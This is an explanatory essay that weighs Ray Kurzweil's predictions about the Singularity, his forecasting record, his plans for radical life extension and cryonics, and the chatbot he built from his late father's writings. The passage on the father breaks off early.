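# Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity, the end of death and the re-creation of his father

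## What does Kurzweil predict, and how good is the argument?

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and futurist, best known for predicting that artificial intelligence will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with it by about 2045. He calls the merger the Singularity. He also expects that medicine will soon extend people's lives faster than they age, and he wants to use AI to re-create his father, who died in 1970. He has worked at Google since 2012.

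Kurzweil made his name as an inventor. He met the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in high school and studied with him at MIT, where he enrolled in 1965. In 1976 his company released the Kurzweil Reading Machine, which scanned printed pages and read them aloud to blind people. Stevie Wonder bought one, and their friendship led to a second company and a synthesizer, released in 1984, that could pass for a grand piano. Early speech-recognition software followed. Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of this work. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began charting trends to predict what the world would be like when he finished a project. He developed the charts into books: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

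The word "singularity" was in use before Kurzweil adopted it. In mathematics it means a point where a function has no defined value, and in physics the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had talked about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested how this might happen. A machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one, and Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay that forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

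Kurzweil kept the term "Singularity" but uses it to mean a fusion of people with AI, whereas many futurists mean the moment when AI starts to improve itself. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Nautilus' review of his latest book, draws this distinction.

### How the 2005 book gets to 2045

Kurzweil's argument begins with the price of computing. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially, with each doubling taking about as long as the last or less. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to anything that consists mainly of processing information, including DNA sequencing.

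Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as part of a longer trend of exponential growth in computing power. He starts the trend with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census and counts the chip as the fifth technology in it. By the 1950s engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, and transistors replaced them. He expects another technology to replace chips when they reach their own limit.

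To compare computer hardware with the brain, Kurzweil estimates in *The Singularity Is Near* that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second would match the function of every region of the brain. He also mentions estimates a hundred times lower, or 10¹⁴. An error of that size would move his forecast by only about seven years, because a factor of a hundred is just under seven doublings and he assumes one doubling a year. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020.

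Kurzweil concedes that hardware does not think by itself, and his plan for the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and engineers would copy its methods. He predicted that by 2029 a computer with both the hardware and the software would pass the Turing test, which means conversing by text so well that judges take it for a person.

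The step from there to 2045 is odder. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it page by page:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, and so will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second every year.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶.
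4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. The computing added each year will then be a billion times the capacity of the whole human race.

In the early 2030s, the world would already be adding one humanity's worth of calculation every year. Kurzweil considers this too small a change to call the Singularity, and reserves the name for when the yearly addition is a billion times larger. AI Impacts could find no reason why the first milestone would leave society more or less intact while the second would transform it. The group also noted that Kurzweil argues software will improve fast but never compares its speed, in years, with that of hardware.

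The growth rate is a further problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in roughly thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Computing has never sustained a pace close to that. Kurzweil got this rate by assuming "doubly exponential" growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

### The same dates, with slower computers

Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicts that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity will arrive around 2045. He also says that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did in 2005, which makes it possible to check the growth rate.

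That is about 13.5 doublings. Spread over the 18 years to 2023, it comes to one every 16 months, which is also the doubling time he states. In 2005 he had put it at about a year. The gap between 12 months and 16 looks minor, but it compounds:

| Period | Growth if computing doubles every 12 months | Growth at the measured rate, about every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2023 | 262,000 times | 11,200 times |
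| 2023–2045 | 4.2 million times | 89,000 times |
| 2005–2045 | 1.1 trillion times | 1 billion times |

Kurzweil was right that computing would improve exponentially, and the 11,200-fold improvement is far more than a linear forecast would have predicted. But his 2045 calculation depends on the doubling time shrinking, and it did not shrink. At 16 months each, the last thirty doublings would take forty years, so if they started in the early 2030s, they would end in the early 2070s. Extra spending could not make up the difference. Computing would be about a millionfold short in 2045, and the entire world economy is only around a hundred times the trillion dollars a year that he assumed.

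The 2024 version avoids this by redefining the Singularity. In 2005, Kurzweil defined it as the year in which new machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. Now he defines it as the time when people extend their own minds "millions-fold" by linking them to computers. Even if everyone alive got a millionfold boost, the total would be about a thousand times smaller than the old figure. The predicted date is still the same, which is a little suspicious.

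He has also changed his account of how the software will be developed, this time for the better. He now emphasizes deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from data, over brain scanning. Kurzweil presents deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Engineers developed it without first working out how the neocortex produces those powers.

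That detour shows why cheaper computing is a poor measure of intelligence. Kurzweil himself describes the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that searched for proofs by combining axioms. If it has ten axioms to choose from at each step and the proof is twenty steps long, there are 10²⁰ combinations to search. Each extra step multiplies the search by ten, so with the 89,000-fold cheaper computing of 2045, the same money would extend the proofs it can handle by fewer than five steps. Modern neural networks get far more out of the same hardware because they use a better method, and nobody can predict from a chart of prices when better methods will arrive.

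### Three objections to the curves

Kurzweil's broadest chart plots milestones of history, from the first life through language and printing to the personal computer, and the gaps between them shrink at a steady rate. Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that he had picked the milestones to fit the pattern. People also remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so almost any list of "great events" will cluster near the present. Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists drawn up by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern in all of them. This clears him of cherry-picking but does little to rule out the bias of memory, since the compilers of all fifteen lists shared it.

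The same weakness affects Kurzweil's most quoted number, his prediction that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The addition is correct, but "progress" has no unit. That is why this curve doesn't deserve to be taken seriously, unlike the hardware curve, which measures calculations per second per dollar.

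A more technical objection is that real exponentials don't last. Bacteria in a dish double until the food runs out, and then the curve flattens into an S. *The Economist* once made fun of reasoning from such trends by extrapolating the number of blades on a razor. Kurzweil joked in reply that shavers are not yet an information technology. His serious answer is that each technology does follow an S-curve, but as it flattens, engineers come under pressure to find a successor, and the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He accepts that physics sets a final limit and expects computing to reach it late this century.

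This is a decent reply, and the record since 1890 supports it. But that record includes only four shifts from one technology to the next, and they don't guarantee a fifth. In 1999 he named a candidate for the fifth, predicting that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of computing circuitry by 2019. They weren't, but computing kept getting cheaper on silicon, as he had predicted it would.

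The objection that is hardest to answer comes from economists. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that, from 1971, the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law grew about 18-fold in a little over forty years. Kurzweil had partly answered this in a 2001 essay, where he argued that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more useful. That is true, but the number of researchers needed doubles about every ten years, and the supply of people is limited. The trend must eventually slow down unless something other than people can do the research.

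### Is the intelligence explosion a different claim?

Kurzweil conflates two ideas here. His hardware trend is an ordinary exponential with a roughly fixed doubling time, and human engineers can sustain it. In Good's intelligence explosion, the designers also get better, so each doubling can come sooner than the last. If the first doubling took twelve months, the next six, then three, and so on, the whole infinite series would take 24 months. In reality such a series would stop at some point, but the example shows how much the two kinds of growth differ.

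Kurzweil includes Good's mechanism. In his 2005 account, machine intelligence gains access to its own design and improves it in ever faster cycles. But he bases his dates on hardware projections.

Evidence on the question arrived in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

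That is evidence for Good's mechanism. It is only weak evidence that progress simply follows the price of computing, though cheap computing made these systems possible.

The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

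An explosion also requires more than a doubled pace, because the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what doubling the pace would take. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Since the easy discoveries go first, the figure may by now be nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that their labour has sped up about twelve times.

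Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find applies here too, but AI supplies more and more labour to find them. Progress keeps accelerating if that labour grows faster than the difficulty, and the speed-up fades if it grows more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. That is encouraging for the explosion view, but the evidence covers only about a year.

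Within days, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a bolder conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the member who expected it soonest gave even odds of it arriving before 2029.

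If they are right, Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 was too cautious. The sixteen years he leaves between that and the Singularity also become hard to explain, because an intelligence explosion would not depend on computing getting cheaper at the usual rate. The best defence of 2045 is that merging with AI means putting hardware into human brains, which could take a long time however clever the machines are. But that is a claim about medicine, and the price of computing is little evidence either way.

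The sceptics who expected another "AI winter", a collapse of progress and funding like the one in the late 1980s, were wrong. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio thought it would be at least two decades before a computer could describe what was in a picture. The following month, Google showed a system that could.

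### How good is his record?

Kurzweil says his record of predictions is excellent. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years off. Those two groups make up 86% of the total. He called another 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Kurzweil marks some of his predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried devices in shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counts "Most portable computers will not have keyboards" as true, by treating cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* attacks this habit. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. The article objects that if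 shrinking into a phone counts as disappearing, computers had already disappeared when he spoke.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the same forecasts into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The results informed *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which includes Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies.

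Armstrong repeated the exercise for the forecasts about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The score was much worse, with about 24% graded true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. Half of all grades were outright "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all graded false and all about lifelike virtual presence or touch at a distance.

The gradings rule out Kurzweil's own figure of 86%, but none of these percentages has a proper baseline. "Computers will be faster" and "nanotube lattices will be common" each count as one prediction, and nobody knows what another informed forecaster would have scored in 1999. Kurzweil did at least write down his forecasts with dates, which most futurists avoid.

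The individual predictions are more informative than the totals. In his best-known success, Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997, as Fortune noted. He also foresaw a worldwide network connecting people with each other and with most of human knowledge.

Kurzweil's forecast for brain scanning is among his clearest misses. He expected effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, but scientists do not have them. In 2024 they completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. His forecast for the nanotube chips was also a miss. He expected tabletop machines that build almost anything from cheap raw materials in the 2020s, but in the new book he moves them to the 2030s.

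A reader who commented on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimates how much hardware and biology will change but does much better on software. This is strange, because his method is to extrapolate hardware trends. It is also a reason to trust his date for human-level AI more than his dates for changes inside the body.

Kurzweil has bet money on one of his forecasts. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the strict rules. Three judges each question the computer and three human rivals for two hours per contestant. The computer has to fool at least two of the judges, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the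 three people.

Chatbots passed easier versions of the test some time ago. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil declined to claim victory and predicted a long run of dubious passes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the actual human. The harder test lasts two hours, with a judge who is trying to catch the machine out.

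No one has reported that the bet is settled. Forecasters on Metaculus have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%, in response to a question posted by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Few researchers may care about the result by the time someone runs the test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge, notes that the field largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

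## How does he expect to escape death, and does the evidence support him?

Kurzweil's forecasts about the body have fared worse than his forecasts about software, and his plan for staying alive depends on them. He doesn't expect a single cure for ageing. He hopes to use the medicine of each decade to survive until the next, better kind arrives, and he calls the stages "bridges". An extract from his latest book, *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* (2024), describes four of them:

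1. Diet, lifestyle and supplements delay disease now.
2. During the 2020s, AI and biotechnology defeat degenerative diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.
3. In the 2030s, nanobots (hypothetical robots small enough to work inside blood vessels and the brain) repair the body cell by cell, much as a garage keeps an old car running.
4. In the 2040s, people copy the information in their brains to computers and keep backups.

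He has arranged for Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, to store his body in liquid nitrogen if he dies before the later bridges are available.

Accidents could still kill people under this plan, and in NPR's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* Kurzweil says, "I don't guarantee immortality". But in an interview republished by CuencaHighLife, he said that human lifespan has no upper limit.

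### From 250 pills a day to 80

Kurzweil's father died of heart disease at 58, and Kurzweil developed type 2 diabetes at 35. He wrote *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) and *Transcend* (2009) with Terry Grossman, a doctor who specialises in longevity. Much of their advice is ordinary. In Time's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), he recommends vegetables, legumes, olive oil, exercise and, for some people, statins. Entrepreneur's *Here's What Futurist Ray Kurzweil Is Ingesting* describes a breakfast of berries, smoked fish, dark chocolate, soy milk and porridge.

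Kurzweil also takes an unusual number of supplements. In November 2004 an interviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind put the number at more than 250 a day. Isegoria's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Pulls Out All the Stops (and Pills)* (2008), quoting Wired, gives 180 to 210 and mentions an employee who sorted them into daily doses. Else (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil*, gives more than 150. By 2015 he was down to 100, and in 2024 to about 80. He has also sold supplements, through a business that offered "healthy chocolates", according to PBS NewsHour.

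Around the time of *Fantastic Voyage*, he spent a day a week at a clinic. Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of alternative medicine, lists the treatments as intravenous vitamins, acupuncture and chelation, which uses drugs that bind metals in the blood. He also took infusions of phosphatidylcholine, a fat found in cell membranes. He told Time that it makes up about 90% of the membrane in a ten-year-old and 10% in a ninety-year-old. Those figures can't be right, because phosphatidylcholine is typically around half of the phospholipid in human membranes, and cells couldn't lose most of it and keep working.

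Randomised trials offer little support for the supplements. A 2012 Cochrane review by Goran Bjelakovic and colleagues pooled 78 trials of antioxidants, with nearly 297,000 participants, and found no benefit to survival. Beta-carotene and vitamin E seemed to raise the death rate slightly. Erikka Loftfield and colleagues followed 390,000 healthy Americans for over twenty years and reported in 2024 that daily multivitamins did not lower the death rate. A 2013 trial of chelation found a modest benefit for heart-attack survivors, but a second trial in 2024, limited to survivors with diabetes, found none. No trial has tested anything like Kurzweil's full combination, so it could in principle do better or worse than its parts.

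Kurzweil's own evidence is his good test results, but one person's results can't show what caused them. He also eats well, exercises, takes prescription drugs and sees doctors often, and nobody can observe what his results would have been without the supplements. He has lived twenty years longer than his father did, but the age-adjusted American death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two thirds since 1970.

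His figures for "biological age" aren't encouraging either. *Futurist Ray Kurzweil pulls out all the stops (and pills)* (2008) reports that he intended to be no more than 40 biologically when the Singularity arrives. At 62 he estimated his biological age at about 20 years below his real one, or about 42, in a profile reposted by An Introspective World (2012). At 67 he put it in the late forties. Tests of biological age can be off by years, but taken at face value, his figures show him ageing at about the normal rate.

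The same profile wrongly reports that his diabetes was "essentially cured". In a speech in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he showed the audience an artificial pancreas, a device worn outside the body that measures glucose and doses insulin. He credited his low cholesterol to Repatha, a prescription drug with the kind of evidence that the supplements lack. In a 2025 trial of about 12,000 high-risk people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke, it cut the rate of heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths by a quarter. Kurzweil also claimed that his cholesterol reading shows he has no plaque in his arteries, but a blood test cannot show that.

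### What escape velocity requires

The second bridge is supposed to lead to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. A gain of exactly one year would keep their remaining time constant, and any larger gain would increase it. Kurzweil told Science Friday in *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that people now get back about four months for every year they live, a net loss of about eight months.

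Four months is a high estimate. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* notes that life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade, or 3.6 months a year, for most of the 20th century. That rise has since slowed. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight longest-lived countries, plus the US and Hong Kong, and found slower gains in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, they expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

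Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked more closely at 450 regions of Western Europe:

| | Men, months gained per year | Women, months gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average region, 1992 to mid-2000s | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Average region, 2018–2019 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Region with the highest life expectancy, 2010–2019 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
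| Needed for *g* = 1 | 12 | 12 |

The third row supports Kurzweil's case, since the leading regions show no sign of hitting a biological ceiling, but their gains are still far below twelve months a year.

But these numbers describe life expectancy at birth, and Kurzweil is 78. Saving infants raises that average but doesn't help someone already old live longer. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) show how much this matters in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. They used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy had previously risen by 0.46 years with each birth year. They expect that gain to fall to between 0.22 and 0.29 years, with no birth year averaging 100.

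But in Switzerland, their worked example, over half of the slowdown comes from ages under five, where few deaths remain to prevent. Only 5% comes from people over 60, so the forecast slowdown is weak evidence that medical progress for older people is stalling. That progress, however, was never close to the *g* = 1 Kurzweil needs. Falling death rates after 60 added about 0.11 years of life per birth year in the earlier period and add 0.09 in the later one. Bonnet and colleagues link the recent European slowdown to deaths between 55 and 74, so child mortality can't explain it.

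Estimates of remaining life can also make it seem that scientific progress has "given back" time when medicine has not improved. A man of 78 has about ten years left on average and roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year. If he survives it, his expected remaining life falls by only about six months instead of a full year, because the new average excludes the men who died.

Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist who introduced the escape-velocity idea, avoided this by using death rates. In *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), he points out that an adult's risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If the death rate at every age fell by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay level as they got older. In rich countries, death rates at older ages have typically fallen by 1 or 2% a year.

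The fall also has to continue indefinitely. A cure for all cancers would add roughly three years to American life expectancy, so *g* would exceed 1 in the year it arrived and then drop back. The Week's *The forever man* reports that Kurzweil once said he would put his other projects aside and find a cure himself if he developed cancer.

### The date keeps moving

| When Kurzweil gave the forecast | When progress would add a year per year | Years to wait |
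|---|---|---|
| 2004 | By about 2014 | 10 |
| 2009 | 2024 | 15 |
| June 2024 | Between 2029 and 2035 | 5 to 11 |
| March 2025 | Around 2032 | 7 |

The 2004 forecast dates from the time of *Fantastic Voyage*, and the 2009 one appears in *Humans Immortal by 2040* (Gaudin, 2009). Over 21 years, the predicted wait has shrunk by three years. At that rate, escape velocity would arrive in the 2070s, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

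He has also narrowed the claim. In 2004 and 2009 he meant human life expectancy in general, which statisticians measure every year. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), another extract from the new book, he expects only "the most diligent and informed people" to escape by around 2030, and no statistical office measures life expectancy for that group.

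### Will AI break the old trend?

Kurzweil accepts that gains in life expectancy slowed. By his figures, American life expectancy rose from 39 to 49 between 1880 and 1900, but only from 74 to 76 between 1980 and 2000, after medicine had turned from infections to chronic disease. He argues that the old trend no longer applies because medicine is becoming an information technology. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulated biology will produce some key data on safety and effectiveness in hours, rather than the years that clinical trials take.

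He is right that a trend can break, and demographers who extrapolate death rates can't rule it out. Even Olshansky makes an exception for technologies that slow ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues for optimism because researchers are at last trying to treat ageing and not just the diseases it brings, though few of their therapies have reached patients. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's life, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*. But de Grey, himself an optimist, argued that long-lived species should gain proportionally much less from treatments that mimic starvation, the best-studied way of extending animals' lives. He also thought that, with about $100 million a year, scientists could probably triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years, but they had not done so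 by 2014.

The weak point in Kurzweil's reply is that parts of biology became information technologies long ago. He notes that sequencing a genome cost about $50 million in 2003 and $399 in early 2023. Sequencing became 125,000 times cheaper, but life expectancy did not rise in proportion, and for most of that period its yearly gains in Europe were shrinking. In 2010 he told Time that the power of these technologies was doubling every year. If *g* had also doubled every year and reached four months in 2024, it would have been eleven minutes in 2010.

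His favourite example is Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says the company found in two days with simulated trials. Moderna did settle on its design within about two days of seeing the virus's genome, helped by years of research on related viruses. It then ran a trial with 30,000 people, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months after the design was finished. The testing was fast by historical standards but took about 170 times as long as the design.

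AI-designed drugs show the same imbalance. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a fatal lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. The company went from the target to a candidate for testing in about 18 months. Human trials began in 2021, and the first promising evidence that the drug works came in November 2024, from a small, short trial with 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.

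Other drugs have had mixed results. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose design relied heavily on computer simulation, succeeded in two large final-stage trials in late 2025. Earlier that year Recursion, a leading AI drug company, abandoned its most advanced drug when longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, which is typical. The sample was small, with only ten drugs in the second phase. Still, AI so far seems better at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body than at predicting which ones will work as treatments.

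Regulators are moving a little in Kurzweil's direction. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced plans to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown tissue. Replacing human trials is harder, and ageing is about the hardest place to start. The Repatha trial followed its patients for a median of more than four years, and a trial of a drug that slowed ageing would need at least as long to show lower death rates. Doctors could rely on a simulator instead only if they already knew that its predictions were right, and they would learn that from long trials. Much better AI will probably find better drugs, but it can't shorten the years needed to observe how people age, which leaves very little time before 2032.

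### Could anyone build the nanobots?

Kurzweil's third bridge depends on nanobots that would destroy germs and repair cells. They would also adjust the hormones, oxygen and toxins in the blood, taking over from most of the major organs. The idea derives from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1980s proposal for "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions.

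The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, attacked the proposal in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms, and that an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would not all fit, because they are made of atoms too, and they would stick to whatever they picked up. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He added that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make an ounce or so of material, so assemblers would be useless unless they could copy themselves.

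Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He cited ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, as a working alternative. They position whole molecules, which then react through ordinary chemistry. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley asked what chemistry they would use instead.

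Kurzweil sided with Drexler in 2005. Drexler was right on the narrow point that molecular assembly is possible in principle, since ribosomes do it. But no experiment has yet answered Smalley's last question. Chemists have since built molecular machines, and Fraser Stoddart, Jean-Pierre Sauvage and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel prize for the early ones. The prize committee compared the state of the field to that of electric motors in the 1830s. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made an artificial molecule that links amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. It took about twelve hours per link, while a ribosome makes up to 20 links a second, which is nearly a million times faster.

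Medicine may not need Drexler's assemblers. In 2018 researchers in China and Arizona folded DNA into tiny tubes that opened inside mice when they met a marker on tumour blood vessels, releasing a clotting drug. These tubes are the closest thing yet to a medical nanobot. Each carries one drug, responds to one signal, and has no computer or means of steering. In 2010 Kurzweil cited a tiny device that had cured diabetes in rats as a forerunner. He described it as a container with pores that let insulin out, and fifteen years later he wears an insulin device outside his own body.

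### Subsense and the link to the brain

Kurzweil also wants nanobots to connect the brain to computers in the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto that hopes to build such a link without surgery. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that a patient would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray, and they would travel into the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity.

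Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. At the launch it displayed a non-working mock-up of a cap. Subsense (2026) describes itself as "preclinical", meaning it has not begun trials in people, and it is aiming at medical uses first.

These nanoparticles are not nanobots in Kurzweil's sense either, since the coils outside the head would control them. The method may still be useful. Other researchers have already stimulated the brains of mice using magnetic fields and injected particles. But Kurzweil's forecast also requires reading thoughts in detail, from many brain regions at once, and safely enough for healthy people to want it.

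Elon Musk's company Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant, in January 2024, even though it used electrodes, which other teams had been testing in people since 2004. At the same pace, Subsense would treat its first patient around 2030. By Oreskovic's count, Neuralink's implants have let roughly a dozen people control computers with their thoughts, which is wonderful for someone who is paralysed. But each of the early implants has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The fourth bridge, a complete backup, would have to capture every neuron and its connections.

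### If he dies first

One advantage of cryonics over the bridges is that it has no deadline. Technicians replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze, so that the body turns glassy as it cools instead of forming ice crystals that would tear its cells. They then store it at −196 °C in the hope that someone will invent a way to repair it.

Some steps in cryonic preservation have worked on animal organs. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota vitrified rat kidneys (cooled them to a glass-like state), stored them for up to 100 days, and warmed them using iron nanoparticles. The kidneys were then transplanted into rats and kept them alive. A human body is thousands of times larger than a rat kidney, and large organs tend to crack or warm unevenly. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from liquid-nitrogen temperature. The best-preserved brain is a pig's, which won a prize in 2018 because its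 connections remained visible under the microscope. But the method begins with a chemical fixative that kills the tissue, so at best it would save a brain for scanning.

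## What has he made from his father's papers, and could it bring his father back?

Nobody preserved Fredric Kurzweil's brain when he died in 1970, so his son Ray has to work mostly from the papers he left. So far Ray has made a working chatbot that answers questions with lines from his father's writings. He also forecasts a re-creation with his father's personality and memories, and eventually a body, which would be a different kind of thing from the chatbot rather than a more advanced version of it.

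### Fredric's boxes

Fredric was a conductor, pianist and music teacher in Vienna. In 1937 an American philanthropist, Gertrude Sumner Ely, heard him perform and told him to get in touch if he ever needed anything. After the Nazis annexed Austria the next year, Fredric, who was Jewish, wrote to her, and she sponsored his American visa. NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* retells the story from *Artificial: A Love Story* (2023), a graphic memoir by Ray's daughter Amy, who never met her grandfather.

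In New York, Fredric taught Ray the piano from the age of six and told him that computers would one day make music. Ray was 22 when Fredric died. Kushner (2009) reports in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Ray kept 50 boxes of his father's things, including letters, music, bills and a doctoral thesis. Amy also found lecture notes, love letters, job applications and careful financial ledgers. She connects the hoarding to Vienna, where having the right document could save a Jewish family's life. The family has found no recording of Fredric's voice.

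### What the Dad Bot does

Kurzweil began the project in 2016. His team at Google was developing Talk to Books, which Google released in 2018. A user typed a question, and the software searched more than 100,000 books for the sentences that best answered it. It had learned which replies tend to follow which remarks from about a billion pairs of conversational sentences, so it could find a good answer even when that answer shared no words with the question. For the chatbot, Kurzweil replaced the books with his father's writings. Amy learned to read her grandfather's handwriting and typed up many of the documents.

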